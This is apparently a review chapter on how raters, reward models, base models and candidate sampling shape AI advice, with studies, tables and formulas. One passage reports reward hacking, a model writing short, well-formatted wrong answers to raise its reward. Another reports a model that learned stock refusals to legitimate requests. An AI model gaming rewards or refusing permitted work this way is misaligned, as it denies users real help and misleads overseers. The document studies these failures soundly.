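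Giving the reward model the criterion that applies doesn't fully solve the problem. In the original data, raters judged helpfulness on ordinary requests and harmlessness on attempts to provoke bad behavior. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar trained three kinds of reward model that received the criterion, then tested them with the criteria swapped, using artificial labels from Siththaranjan and colleagues. All three were less than 55% accurate, where guessing would give 50%. Accuracy rose when the training data included more of the swapped combinations, and models with a separate output for each criterion did better than one that took the criterion as extra input. Similarly, if a reward model's training data showed raters favoring attention to family only in questions about home life, the model might not apply that standard to a question about college.

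Another approach is to build a dataset whose criteria conflict less. For *Hummer*, Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) measured conflict by training a reward model on all the criteria, training it further on one, and averaging the squares of its losses in accuracy on the others. Anthropic's data scored 85.0 and UltraFeedback 67.2, which correspond to typical losses of about 9 and 8 percentage points. The researchers then had GPT-4 examine 400 pairs of answers from UltraFeedback. It named 37 criteria and condensed them to six that conflicted little: accuracy, conciseness, depth, empathy, tone and specificity. GPT-4 also scored every pair on all six, and each pair was assigned to the criterion on which its answers differed most. The new dataset scored 14.4, a typical loss of about 4 points.

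This is useful for a developer who wants to improve one quality without harming the rest. It is less useful for advice, because GPT-4 chose criteria that rarely conflict, while the student's goals conflict even if the dataset doesn't cover them. Sorting each pair under its most clear-cut criterion also leaves out how a person would trade that criterion against the others, which a reward model must learn in order to weigh goals.

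### Reward models that score attributes separately

A reward model can also keep its criteria apart until the last step. An early example is ArmoRM, which Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*. It gives each answer 19 scores for attributes such as helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. A small network then reads the prompt and sets the weights:

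$$R(x,y) = \sum_{k=1}^{19} g_k(x)\, r'_k(x,y)$$

Here r′_k is the score for attribute k, and g_k(x) is its weight for prompt x. The weights are never negative and add up to 1. Most of the weight can go to safety for a prompt that might draw out something dangerous, or to correctness for a math question. Most of the attribute scores rose with answer length, so the researchers subtracted enough of the verbosity score from each to remove the correlation.

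ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, which tests how often a reward model gives the better of two answers the higher score. The plain Bradley–Terry model it started from scored 83.6. Most of the gain came from reasoning and difficult chat questions, and ArmoRM did slightly worse on easy chat. It also learned from additional data, so the separate scores may not account for the whole improvement.

*Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) trained one model, the same size as ArmoRM, on pairwise preferences and attribute ratings together. The model matched ArmoRM's average of 90.4 on RewardBench's four main categories using 20,000 examples with attribute ratings, while ArmoRM used about 585,000.

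The reward model's design can also affect the primary model. *Pragma-VL* (2026) compared three reward models for training a model that handles images and text. With a single-score reward model, the primary model learned to give stock refusals to harmful and legitimate requests alike, and it performed far worse than before training. A reward model that learned helpfulness and harmlessness scores in parallel worked best. The third learned the separate scores first, froze them and then learned how to combine them, but it brought only marginal gains. Separate scores are therefore not enough if they are combined badly.

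Fixed weights can reward worse answers even when each goal is scored correctly. In *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained a model on math problems with equal weights for a correct answer, the right format and an acceptable length. Within five training steps, the total reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 while accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090, because the model had learned to write short, properly formatted wrong answers. A model that gives advice could similarly learn to mention every goal without weighing them if both score equally well, since mentioning them is much easier.

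The researchers' remedy is to raise the weight of any criterion that lags, fluctuates or stops improving. The table shows results for Qwen3-4B-Instruct, averaged over three math benchmarks.

| Training | Accuracy | Format | Length | Average of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.9 | 25.6 | 56.4 | 46.0 |
| Fixed equal weights | 37.5 | 94.4 | 94.2 | 75.4 |
| Adaptive weights | 60.7 | 70.2 | 69.3 | 66.8 |

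Although adaptive weights produced far more correct answers, fixed weights had the higher average. Anyone who uses a math model would prefer the adaptive version, but that preference already gives accuracy more weight. For the student's question, people could reasonably disagree about which column matters most. Adaptive weights would not settle the disagreement, because they depend on what is hard for the model to learn, not on what the asker cares about.

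### Where the weights come from

ArmoRM's weights depend on the prompt, but its developers fitted them to ten datasets of pairwise preferences. The people or AI judges who made those choices therefore still determine how much each attribute counts. Two students who type the same words get the same weights, even if one puts family first and the other her career. Weights that depend only on the prompt may also oversimplify how people judge. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) argues that a person's criteria also depend on the two answers she is comparing. A rater might think of family only because one of the answers mentions it.

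The weights implied by raters' choices vary widely between datasets. Movva and colleagues estimated how much various features, several of which matter for advice, raise or lower an answer's chance of being chosen, after controlling for length.

| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in win rate, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless data | Gives direct advice instead of asking clarifying questions | +7 |
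| Reddit | Gives a definitive, unqualified answer | +8 |
| PRISM | Asserts a definite opinion instead of staying neutral | −8 |
| Community Alignment | Stresses practical steps over mindset | +17 |
| Community Alignment | Makes the answer depend on the asker's preferences and circumstances | +1 |

Raters of Anthropic's data tended to prefer answers that skipped clarifying questions, and raters in Community Alignment, a dataset with deliberately varied answers, gave conditional advice almost no credit. These preferences could hurt a student who hasn't stated her priorities. The datasets also differ in their prompts and candidate answers, so the raters may not be the only reason the results differ.

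Developers could ask people how much weight they give each goal, but what people say may not match how they rate answers. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) compared the priorities that 1,396 PRISM participants stated with their ratings of 29,347 answers. Length, which the survey had not mentioned, had the strongest association with ratings. An answer one standard deviation longer than the others to the same prompt scored 5.6 points higher on a 100-point scale, while the same increase in relevance to the prompt was associated with 3.7 points. Phrases expressing caution made almost no difference to ratings, although participants had rated the importance of safety at 80 out of 100 on average.

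Participants may still have been right about their own priorities. Cautious phrases were a poor measure of safety, because they barely predicted whether people saw an answer as safe. Participants who gave an attribute high priority tended to favor models that other people saw as strong on it. Participants also found longer answers more informative and thought they covered more viewpoints, so some of the weight on length may reflect a preference for substance. But a reward model learns from the text, and it could learn the preference for length without the reasons behind it.

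Xiong and Singh suggest estimating each objective's weight from how often people report it as a reason for their preferences. That would make the weights explicit, but a pool that mentioned career four times as often as family would again produce a career weight of 0.8. Developers can instead set the weights by hand, which replaces the raters' priorities with the developers' own, or let each user choose them. Even then, someone has to decide which attributes the reward model scores. If it has no score for how well an answer serves family, the student cannot give family more weight.

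## What limits diversity besides the raters

If a developer replaced its raters with a representative sample of its users, those people would still choose among answers that a language model had written, and their choices would adjust a model that already had tendencies. A wider pool of raters changes only the preferences used in training, while *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) treats a trained model as the joint product of those preferences, the way developers sample candidate answers, and the reference model it is trained to stay close to.

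### Candidate answers that resemble each other

Let μ_i be the probability that the model writing the candidates produces an answer of type i. If it writes each candidate independently, the chance that a pair contains one answer of type i and one of a different type j is

$$P(i \text{ and } j) = 2\,\mu_i\,\mu_j$$

If the model mentions the student's family in 5% of its answers, only 9.5% of pairs will contain one answer that mentions family and one that doesn't. In about 90% of pairs, neither answer mentions it, so raters can't reward the model for raising the subject.

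*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) compared the answers that models usually give with the answers people want. The polling company YouGov recruited 3,000 adults in each of five countries (the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India), with each sample matched to the national population on age, gender, education and region. Each of the 15,000 participants saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel tips or help talking to one's mother, and picked the best of four answers to each.

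Most of the answer sets varied along one of two dimensions that Inglehart and Welzel found in the World Values Survey, a long-running international poll. The first contrasts traditional values, such as religion, family ties and respect for authority, with secular-rational values, such as reason and openness to social change. The second contrasts survival values, meaning economic and physical security, with self-expression values, such as individual autonomy. The student's wish to stay near her family leans toward traditional values, and her worry about debt reflects survival values.

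For each prompt, the researchers offered people one answer from each end of a dimension, one balanced answer, and the default answer of Llama-3.3-70B. A secular-rational or self-expression answer counted as 1, a balanced one as 0.5, and a traditional or survival one as 0. Each person's score on a dimension was the average of their choices. The researchers also had 21 models answer each prompt 20 times, and used GPT-4o to judge which way each answer leaned compared with the balanced one.

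People's scores varied widely in every country, but nearly all the models' English answers leaned toward secular-rational and self-expression values. Only 41% of people scored at least as high on both dimensions as the lowest score any model got on each. The models leaned less strongly in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some shifted toward traditional and survival values.

The 41% figure may exaggerate the mismatch, because it leaves out every case in which a participant chose the default answer. Americans did so 61% of the time, Italians 53%, the French 51%, Brazilians 45% and Indians 35%. On many everyday questions, people preferred the answer a model would have given anyway. Because these cases are left out, each score is also based on few choices. If the two dimensions had equal numbers of prompts, a typical American's score on each came from about three choices. With so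 few choices, someone picking at random would typically score a quarter of the scale away from the middle.

Zhang and colleagues had good reason to leave these choices out, because the default answer usually leaned secular-rational or self-expression and so gave participants two options on that side. When they put the choices back, scores moved toward self-expression, but a substantial share of people in every country still leaned toward survival values.

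The survey also found that people disagreed within each country, but scores differed little between the five countries, perhaps because the prompts were not political. For questions like these, a developer might find nearly as much variety among raters in one country as in five.

### Asking for answers that differ

Developers usually get several candidate answers by running the same prompt repeatedly at a "temperature" above zero, which makes each word choice more random. This varies the wording, but Zhang and colleagues found that higher temperatures did not consistently widen the range of values. Averaged across models, a set of four answers contained at least one traditional answer for only 15% of prompts and at least one survival answer for 30%.

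One proposed method is negatively correlated sampling, in which each answer makes another of the same kind less likely to appear in the set. The simplest version asks one model to write all four answers together and tells it that they should "represent diverse values". Coverage of traditional values rose to 60% and of survival values to 53%, although the instruction named neither. The models could therefore write such answers but seldom did by default.

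The researchers then tested whether ordinary candidates are too similar for training to pick up people's values. They took about 5,500 prompts from PRISM and had GPT-4o choose, from each set of candidates, the answer that best fit one particular value, much as a pool of raters who all agree would. They trained Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters on these choices, then had GPT-4o compare each trained model's answers with the original model's. A win rate of 50% means training made no difference. The table shows the larger model's win rates when GPT-4o always chose the most traditional answer.

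| Training method | One model, independent answers | 21 models, PRISM's own answers | One model, negatively correlated answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten preferred answers shown in the prompt | 50.5% | 51.6% | 58.5% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 50.2% | 54.1% | 70.8% |
| Direct preference optimization (DPO) | 49.8% | 52.9% | 81.6% |
| Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) | 61.6% | 58.9% | 79.4% |

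The four methods mostly failed with independent answers, even when the answers came from 21 different models. However, GRPO had some success with traditional values, and DPO reached 67.6% when training the smaller model toward self-expression. Some GRPO results are hard to compare because the researchers had to penalize movement away from the starting model more heavily for some datasets than for others. With a weak penalty, models trained on PRISM's answers replied "no" to almost everything. The DPO runs in the table all used the same penalty.

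With ordinary candidate answers, DPO gave nearly the same result whether GPT-4o always chose the most traditional answer or the most secular one. Inaccurate labels don't explain this, because GPT-4o also judged the results, so the trained models only had to learn GPT-4o's own standard. If replacing every rater with someone of the opposite outlook makes so little difference, adding a few people with other views will hardly matter.

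The same result shows a risk in using varied candidate answers. When the answers differ, raters' choices affect the model much more, and so do the biases of a narrow pool. A developer that adopted negatively correlated sampling but kept 40 like-minded raters could end up with a more one-sided model than before.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they tested their method on only two dimensions of values. The method also did not help in every case. When they used examples in the prompt to steer the smaller model toward survival values, negatively correlated answers gave a win rate of 42.8%, compared with 49.4% for PRISM's answers.

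Variety in values may not be enough for the student. A model that writes four answers with diverse values might favor career in one, family in another, saving money in the third and adventure in the fourth. A rater who wants an answer that weighs these goals against each other would still have no such answer to choose. A developer could instead ask for answers that differ in how many goals they cover and how they resolve the conflict, but these experiments did not test that.

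### The Community Alignment dataset

Zhang and colleagues used negatively correlated sampling to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. About two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. Llama-3.3-70B generated all the candidate answers. In the first turn of each conversation, raters saw three deliberately varied answers and one default answer, and in later turns all four were varied.

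The instructions told raters to go by their own opinions and to ignore what the company or other people might value. Raters supplied some of the prompts and were encouraged to raise subjects that mattered to them, such as work, religion or family. The developers supplied others, including requests for life and career advice. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see how opinions differ on a single prompt. Raters also explained 44% of their choices in writing.

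No single person could dominate the data. The busiest rater held 249 conversations of at most four turns each, so she made no more than about 0.4% of the comparisons. In Anthropic's early dataset, 20 people averaged about 4% each. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) still had a median of 225 pairs of answers for each of the 200 raters it studied, roughly ten times as many per person as it had from PRISM.

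The pool still fell short of its recruiting targets. The developers wanted it to match the users of generative AI in each country, but 69% of the Indian raters were men. Many people over 55 needed help by video call to use the rating software, and all raters had to know some English because the instructions were in English. Education was the hardest to balance. Even after a second round of recruitment aimed at underrepresented groups, only 8% of the American raters had no education beyond secondary school. The developers also offer a subset of 2,215 people balanced by age, gender and ethnicity, but not by education.

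Collecting wider data does not guarantee that a reward model learns the right things from it. In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) trained small reward models on 25 overlapping subsets of each dataset and compared how well the models predicted a choice when it was in the training data and when it was not. With PRISM, the most important factor was which of the 21 models had written each answer. The reward models had partly learned to recognize the style of popular models, so some of the variety from using 21 models taught them about style rather than values.

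With Community Alignment, the reward models did much worse on choices by raters with at most a secondary education if those choices were not in the training data. These raters' preferences may be harder to predict from other people's. But nearly all of them joined in the second round of recruitment, so a difference in data collection could also be responsible. The researchers found no difference in English proficiency or in the topics discussed. Adding less educated raters did not make the reward models good at predicting the choices of new raters from the same group.

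### Stances learned from example answers

Bhatia and colleagues measured how much the example answers in supervised fine-tuning shape the views a model expresses, before any preference training. They fine-tuned four base models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, on one of two public datasets. At regular intervals during fine-tuning, they had each model answer their 550 value questions five times and used GPT-4o to estimate the probability that each answer supported, opposed or stayed neutral on the issue.

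The models quickly took on the stances of the examples in two datasets, though neither dataset was meant to teach opinions. WildChat consists of real conversations with OpenAI's GPT-3.5, and 72.3% of its relevant answers were neutral. Training on it raised the smallest Llama model's probability of a neutral answer about immigration by 0.38, mostly in the first tenth of training. A language model generated the other dataset, Alpaca, and 67% of its relevant answers were supportive. Training the same Llama model on Alpaca barely changed its probability of a neutral answer about immigration but raised its probability of a supportive one by 0.15.

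The researchers then continued training with preference data from UltraFeedback and Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless dataset. They used DPO, PPO and SimPO, a relative of DPO that needs no reference model and mostly stops adjusting once the preferred answer outscores the rejected one by a set margin. They conclude that this stage changed stances little or not at all, which fits most of their results but not all. After SimPO training on UltraFeedback, for example, support for action on climate change rose by 0.27, more than training on Alpaca had raised support for immigration.

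Their explanation is that the preferred and rejected answers in these datasets usually take the same stance and differ in length, tone or style. To test it, they built an artificial dataset of 9,453 prompts, each with one answer that supported a position and one that opposed it. In one version the supporting answer always won, and in the other the opposing answer always won. The results for immigration with the smallest Llama model depended on the algorithm:

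- With DPO, the probability of support shifted by 0.53 when the supporting answer won. When the opposing answer won, the model moved only partway, and opposition did not become its main stance.
- With SimPO, support rose by only 0.15 when the supporting answer won.
- With PPO, support changed by 0.00 in one version and −0.02 in the other. The model changed more when the researchers weakened the penalty for moving away from the fine-tuned model.

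Raters can therefore change a model's stance if the candidates differ in stance and the algorithm allows that change. The PPO result shows that a strong penalty can cancel the raters' effect even when they all agree and the candidates differ as much as possible.

InstructGPT's raters both wrote example answers and compared the model's answers, but many developers now use examples written by models, such as those in WildChat and Alpaca. If a developer recruits a diverse group of people only to compare answers, most of the model's stances may still come from another company's chatbot.

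A study of much larger models had similar results. In 2026, Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash supervised fine-tuning but no reinforcement learning. These models behaved much like the finished products on tests of moral dilemmas, refusals, unsafe answers and cheating on programming tasks. The team warns that this may not hold for other model families or future versions of Gemini. The team also tested safety rather than advice, and raters could still have influenced the models indirectly if any of the example answers used for fine-tuning came from models trained on raters' preferences.

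*Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) found that a further round of harmless fine-tuning can erase a trained behavior while leaving the model's general abilities intact. A developer who taught a model to cover every goal in a question and then fine-tuned it on ordinary chat would need to check that the model still did so.

### Values that come with the base model

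Developers build a reward model from an existing language model, so the reward model has tendencies before it learns from any comparison. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases From Pretraining*, studied ten leading reward models built on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They gave each one prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had it score every entry in its vocabulary as a possible answer.

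They then compared how the models scored words that psychologists associate with two broad concerns, agency and communion. Agency covers individual goals, with words such as "success", "freedom" and "ability". Communion covers relationships, with words such as "love", "family" and "friends". Across 27 positive versions of the prompt, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. In 27 negative versions, which asked for things like "the worst thing ever", the pattern reversed. The ten highest-scoring words included an average of five communion words and no agency words for Gemma-based models, compared with 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words for Llama-based models.

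One developer trained a Llama-based and a Gemma-based reward model on the same preference data. The Llama-based model gave its highest scores to forms of "freedom", and the Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to forms of "love".

Christian and colleagues traced the difference back to pretraining. Before any reward training, Llama already gave agency words relatively high probabilities as answers to the positive prompts, and Gemma did the same for communion words. This was true of the versions fine-tuned for chat and of the purely pretrained ones. The researchers also calculated which reward would turn one model into the other. The formula for the trained model given earlier can be rearranged to find the reward that separates any two models π₁ and π₂:

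$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi_2(y \mid x)}{\pi_1(y \mid x)} + c(x)$$

The term c(x) is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it doesn't affect their order. The formula can give very rare words extreme values, so the researchers multiplied the log ratio by the average of the two probabilities. With Gemma as the starting model and Llama as the result, "Freedom" had the highest reward among about 85,500 words and symbols, and "Love" had the second lowest. "Freedom" had a higher reward than "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama models (1 to 70 billion parameters) with Gemma models (2 to 27 billion), and the gap generally grew with model size.

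To see whether preference data could remove the difference between Llama and Gemma, the researchers trained their own reward models on Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B with identical data and settings. In a run with about 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed over roughly the first third of training, then stopped narrowing before it closed. In further runs with 13,000 to 106,000 comparisons from another source, more data left a smaller gap. It took about 100,000 comparisons to largely remove the gap, and the source of the data mattered little.

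Large developers collect more comparisons than that, but even those may not always be enough. Reward models built on Qwen still differed from the other two after 100,000 comparisons. Llama and Gemma models from other researchers still showed a striking gap after more than 630,000, perhaps because their training method was designed to preserve the base model's ability to write text.

The difference between agency and communion resembles the student's conflict between career and family. A reward model that favors agency might score the answer about job prospects slightly higher, whoever the raters were. But the experiments used one-word answers to very general questions, so they don't show how the same reward models would score two full pages of college advice.

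Like the reward model, the primary model usually starts from a base model, so correcting the reward model would leave the primary model's own starting tendencies in place. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) shows that such tendencies can persist through later training. Models that saw safety-related text at the end of pretraining refused harmful requests less often before DPO than models that saw ordinary web text, but they lost less of their tendency to refuse during DPO.

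### Honesty and kindness

*Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models* (Murthy, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) studies how models handle a conflict between two goals. In one scenario, a friend asks what you thought of her cake, which you would give one star out of five. You choose one of eight replies, made from four descriptive words and their negatives. People who want to be both honest and kind tend to choose an indirect reply such as "not amazing".

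The researchers estimated how much weight a model gives to each goal from the replies it chooses, using a formula that psychologists developed for people:

$$U(u) = \omega_{\text{inf}}\,U_{\text{inf}}(u) + \omega_{\text{soc}}\,U_{\text{soc}}(u) + \omega_{\text{pre}}\,U_{\text{pre}}(u)$$

U(u) is the total value of reply u. U_inf measures how well the reply conveys the true opinion, U_soc how good it makes the listener feel, and U_pre how well it shows the balance of honesty and kindness the speaker wants to project. The ω terms are the weights. A rater's judgment was described earlier with the same kind of weighted sum, but this one describes the finished model's behavior.

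Murthy and colleagues trained two starting models (Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B) on two preference datasets (UltraFeedback and Anthropic's) with two algorithms (DPO and PPO), producing eight versions. Qwen gave more weight to conveying information than Llama did, whichever dataset and algorithm they used. Training on UltraFeedback increased the weight on information, and training on Anthropic's data increased the weight on kindness, but the two models did not converge. The largest changes came in the first quarter of training. The researchers conclude that the starting model may matter more than the dataset or the algorithm.

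Three features of the experiment weaken this conclusion. Their makers had already instruction-tuned both models, so some of the difference between the models could come from earlier example answers or raters rather than from pretraining. Training on each dataset was short, with one pass of fine-tuning and one of preference training. All the PPO runs also used the same ready-made reward model, ArmoRM, so the choices in each dataset could affect those runs only through the earlier fine-tuning on preferred answers. The DPO runs are a fairer comparison of the datasets, and the difference in the weight on kindness was larger in those runs.

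Instructions also had a strong effect. When the researchers told commercial models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI to be informative, kind or both, the models changed their replies more than people did when given the same goals. If advice works similarly, a student who states her priorities could partly offset a tendency from the model's training.

### How much influence this leaves for raters

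These experiments make it unlikely that raters are the main source of the broad values that small open models express. The table shows what was trained and varied in each experiment.

| Experiment | Models trained | Preference data | What varied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Llama, 8 and 70 billion parameters | PRISM prompts with choices by GPT-4o | Candidate answers, target value, training method |
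| Bhatia and colleagues | Llama and Qwen, 3 to 8 billion | UltraFeedback, Anthropic's data, artificial pairs | Example answers, contrast between candidates, algorithm |
| Christian and colleagues | Llama and Gemma, 2 to 3 billion | Skywork and Unified Feedback, both public | Base model, source and amount of data |
| Murthy and colleagues | Qwen and Llama, 7 to 8 billion | UltraFeedback and Anthropic's data | Starting model, dataset, algorithm |

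None of these studies compared a narrow pool of people with a wide one. The choices in UltraFeedback come from a language model, and most of those in Anthropic's data come from about 20 people. The finding that it matters little which of these two datasets a developer uses is therefore weak evidence about how a thousand varied raters would affect a model. The experiment described earlier, which trained models on different groups' ratings, did vary the raters and found small but measurable effects on toxicity and emotional awareness.

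The public datasets may also understate how much raters matter at large companies. Preference training changed few stances in these experiments largely because the candidates' stances were similar. A company that collects its own data can choose candidates that differ more and train for many more rounds with a weaker penalty. But larger models are not necessarily easier to change, since the gap between Llama and Gemma grew with size. The Gemini results suggest that example answers remain important in the largest models, at least for safety.

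Most of these experiments measured a model's stance on a public issue or its preference for certain words. A model can give the student thoughtful advice while being neutral on immigration, and it can omit her debt even if its answer reflects her values. Raters may have more influence over whether an answer is thorough, asks about her priorities or makes a recommendation, because candidate answers from the same model are more likely to differ in these ways than in their values.

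The causes also affect one another. If the base model and the example answers rarely mention family, few candidates will mention it, and raters who care about family will have few chances to reward those that do. Before hiring more raters, a developer could sample its comparisons and count how many include an answer that covers every goal in the prompt. If very few do, changing the candidates would probably help the student more than changing the raters.

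## How well current models advise on questions with competing goals

A narrow pool of raters affects the student only through the advice she gets, so researchers also need to test that advice. They have done this by forcing models to choose between options, asking people to rate complete answers, and counting how many views an answer covers. Most of the models tested date from 2024 or 2025, and none of the tests includes a question quite like hers.

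### Which values win in everyday dilemmas

In February 2026, Chen, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Growth First, Care Second?*, tested three models on 5,728 dilemmas from Reddit, a site of discussion forums. The posts came from four forums, which covered careers, friendship, and advice for or from men and women. Each dilemma had two options, such as moving to a city or staying in a small town. GPT-4o read the benefits and costs of each option and named the one value behind it, in this case "fulfillment" for moving and "stability" for staying. The researchers grouped the resulting 2,288 values into four broad ones:

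- **Exploration and growth:** autonomy, novelty and personal development
- **Achievement and impact:** competence, success and making a difference
- **Security and stability:** safety and predictability
- **Benevolence and connection:** care for others and lasting relationships

The student's goals roughly fit this scheme. Her career falls under achievement or growth, her worry about debt under security, and her family under connection.

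GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Gemini 2.5 Flash then read each post and had to reply with only "Option 1" or "Option 2". For each pair of values, Chen and colleagues calculated how often the model chose the option behind value i when it competed with value j. They averaged this over the other three values to get a winning rate:

$$R_{ij} = \frac{\text{times the model prefers } i \text{ to } j}{\text{dilemmas in which } i \text{ and } j \text{ compete}}, \qquad R_i = \frac{1}{3}\sum_{j \neq i} R_{ij}$$

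A model that favored no value would score 50% on all four. The rates in the table follow from the differences between values given in the paper, because each contest has one winner and the four rates must therefore average 50%.

| Value | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploration and growth | 56% | 56% | 58% |
| Achievement and impact | 51% | 55% | 53% |
| Security and stability | 51% | 48% | 52% |
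| Benevolence and connection | 43% | 41% | 38% |

Connection came last in all three models, and its gap from each other value was statistically significant. In the career forum, growth led connection by 18 to 24 percentage points and security by 13 to 18. If the models treat the college question like these career posts, they would be less likely to recommend the college near home or the cheap one. Reversing the order of the options had little effect, with about 92.5% of choices staying the same.

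It's less clear that the models were wrong, because Chen and colleagues did not compare the models' choices with those of human advisers, who might also put other goals ahead of connection in many of these posts. Conflicts between security and commitment were among the most common in the women's and friendship forums. If people tend to post when a relationship is going badly, a wise friend would often tell them to leave.

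The method also leaves out most of what makes advice good. The student's public college serves both her budget and her family, but GPT-4o would have had to label it with a single value. A model that would have asked about her priorities, or given a conditional recommendation, still had to pick an option without explaining why. The test measures which values a model favors, and a model that favors none could still give poor advice.

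These models come from three companies, so a pattern they all share can't be due to one company's raters alone. It might be due to similar raters at each company, similar pretraining text, or the dilemmas themselves.

### How people rate the advice

Kumar, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *When AI Gives Advice*, had people judge complete replies to 50 posts from a Reddit forum on self-discipline. Each post had four replies: the top-voted comment, another highly rated comment, and one reply each from GPT-4o and GPT-5, generated in August 2025. The judges were 161 people whose jobs involve giving advice, such as teachers, counselors and human resources staff. Each judge read the replies to two posts without knowing who had written them. They rated each reply on six statements, such as that it was likely to be effective or fit the person's situation, and then ranked the four replies to each post.

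The judges preferred both models to the top-voted comments. GPT-4o scored slightly higher than the newer GPT-5 on every quality except one. The exception was that judges found GPT-5 a little less focused on pleasing the person at the expense of objective guidance. Kumar and colleagues conclude that models that improve on general benchmarks do not automatically give better advice.

GPT-4o's lead is weak evidence for this, because the two models did not differ significantly in the rankings. The researchers also ran GPT-5 on its low-verbosity setting, which may have lowered its ratings if the judges liked longer replies. On 25 of the posts, GPT-4o's replies averaged 191 words and the top-voted comments averaged 113, so length could also explain part of the models' lead over people.

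In a smaller check on 20 posts from November 2025, three of the researchers rated GPT-4o's replies higher than the top-voted comments for likely effectiveness (5.98 versus 4.73 out of 7). They also rated the replies higher for focusing more on pleasing than on objective guidance (5.03 versus 3.45). Evidently, people can find advice too focused on pleasing and still think it more effective.

The judges ranked the replies twice, first from best to worst overall, then by how much each would benefit the person who followed it for several months. The models' lead over the human comments was wider in the second ranking, which also put GPT-4o ahead of GPT-5, though not significantly.

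The wording of the question had a larger effect in a second study, in which 49 new judges compared four revised replies to each of 25 posts. GPT-5 had revised GPT-4o's reply and the top-voted comment twice each, once on its own and once following suggestions from the first group of judges.

| Rank | Best overall | Most long-term benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Human comment, revised by GPT-5 alone | GPT-4o reply, revised by GPT-5 alone |
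| 2 | GPT-4o reply, revised by GPT-5 alone | GPT-4o reply, revised with suggestions |
| 3 | GPT-4o reply, revised with suggestions | Human comment, revised by GPT-5 alone |
| 4 | Human comment, revised with suggestions | Human comment, revised with suggestions |

The same 49 judges read the same replies but ranked a different one first. With so few judges, some of the change could be chance. Length may also matter, because GPT-5 on its own expanded the human comments to an average of 317 words, while the version that followed suggestions stayed at 120 and came last both times.

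If this effect holds up, a developer could change which answers its preference data favor without hiring new raters. The student might be better served by raters who imagine her two years into her degree than by raters who pick whichever answer impresses them now. Kumar and colleagues did not train a model on either set of rankings, so they can't show whether its advice would differ too. The posts in their study also came from people who mostly wanted one thing, more self-discipline.

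### Comfort in place of help

An answer can also please the asker with comfort while leaving out the help they asked for. Ariel and Laban (2026), in *When Empathy Misses the Goal*, call this goal displacement. In their example, a frightened person who has just lost a job and has two months of savings asks what to do first. A useful reply acknowledges the fear, then says to file for unemployment benefits that day, work out monthly spending and check health insurance. A displaced reply says to take time to process the news and lean on friends, with the practical steps missing or hard to find.

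To measure displacement, raters ignore every purely supportive sentence in a reply and judge the rest. They score the reply 0 or 1 if the rest is still a complete answer, no matter how warm the reply is. They score it 2 if the rest is noticeably thin and 3 if almost nothing is left. A reply counts as displaced when its average score is at least 2.

The benchmark, published in October 2026, has 230 scenarios about subjects such as health, money, careers and education. In 65, the asker's plan conflicts with a hard constraint, such as an eligibility deadline. Another 65 have both such a constraint and emotional distress. In 35, the person only wants comfort, and the error is to offer solutions instead. The last 65 have neither a constraint nor distress and serve as a check. Ariel and Laban scored 4,134 replies from 18 models without knowing which model wrote each one. The table shows the percentage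 of replies that failed.

| Model | Constraint only | Constraint and distress | Solutions when the person wanted comfort |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 5.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.0 | 0.0 | 5.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.0 | 1.5 | 8.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 22.9 |
| GPT-4o | 30.8 | 3.1 | 15.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 52.3 | 12.3 | 5.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 6.2 | 20.0 | 41.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | 21.5 | 53.8 | 34.3 |

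The newest models tested almost never replaced help with comfort, but they sometimes offered solutions to people who wanted to be heard. Small open models often made both errors. Across all 18 models, education had the highest displacement rate of any subject, 20.1%, compared with 2.8% for legal questions.

GPT-4o's results suggest that raters overlook some flaws in advice. Kumar and colleagues' judges slightly preferred it to GPT-5, but here it went along with unworkable plans in 31% of cases. The two studies used different questions, and posts about self-discipline may seldom contain a hard constraint. Still, a rater who likes a reply's tone could easily miss that its plan won't work.

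Preference training reduced displacement in OLMo 2, an open model whose developers released a version from each stage of training. On scenarios with both a constraint and distress, the base model and the version after supervised fine-tuning each failed 52.3% of the time. After direct preference optimization, the rate fell to 13.8%. Training on that preference data taught the model to give more substance, whether people or AI made the choices in it. AI judges scored these replies, and such judges agreed only moderately with outside human raters on displacement (0.49 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement), but judging error is unlikely to explain all of a drop this large.

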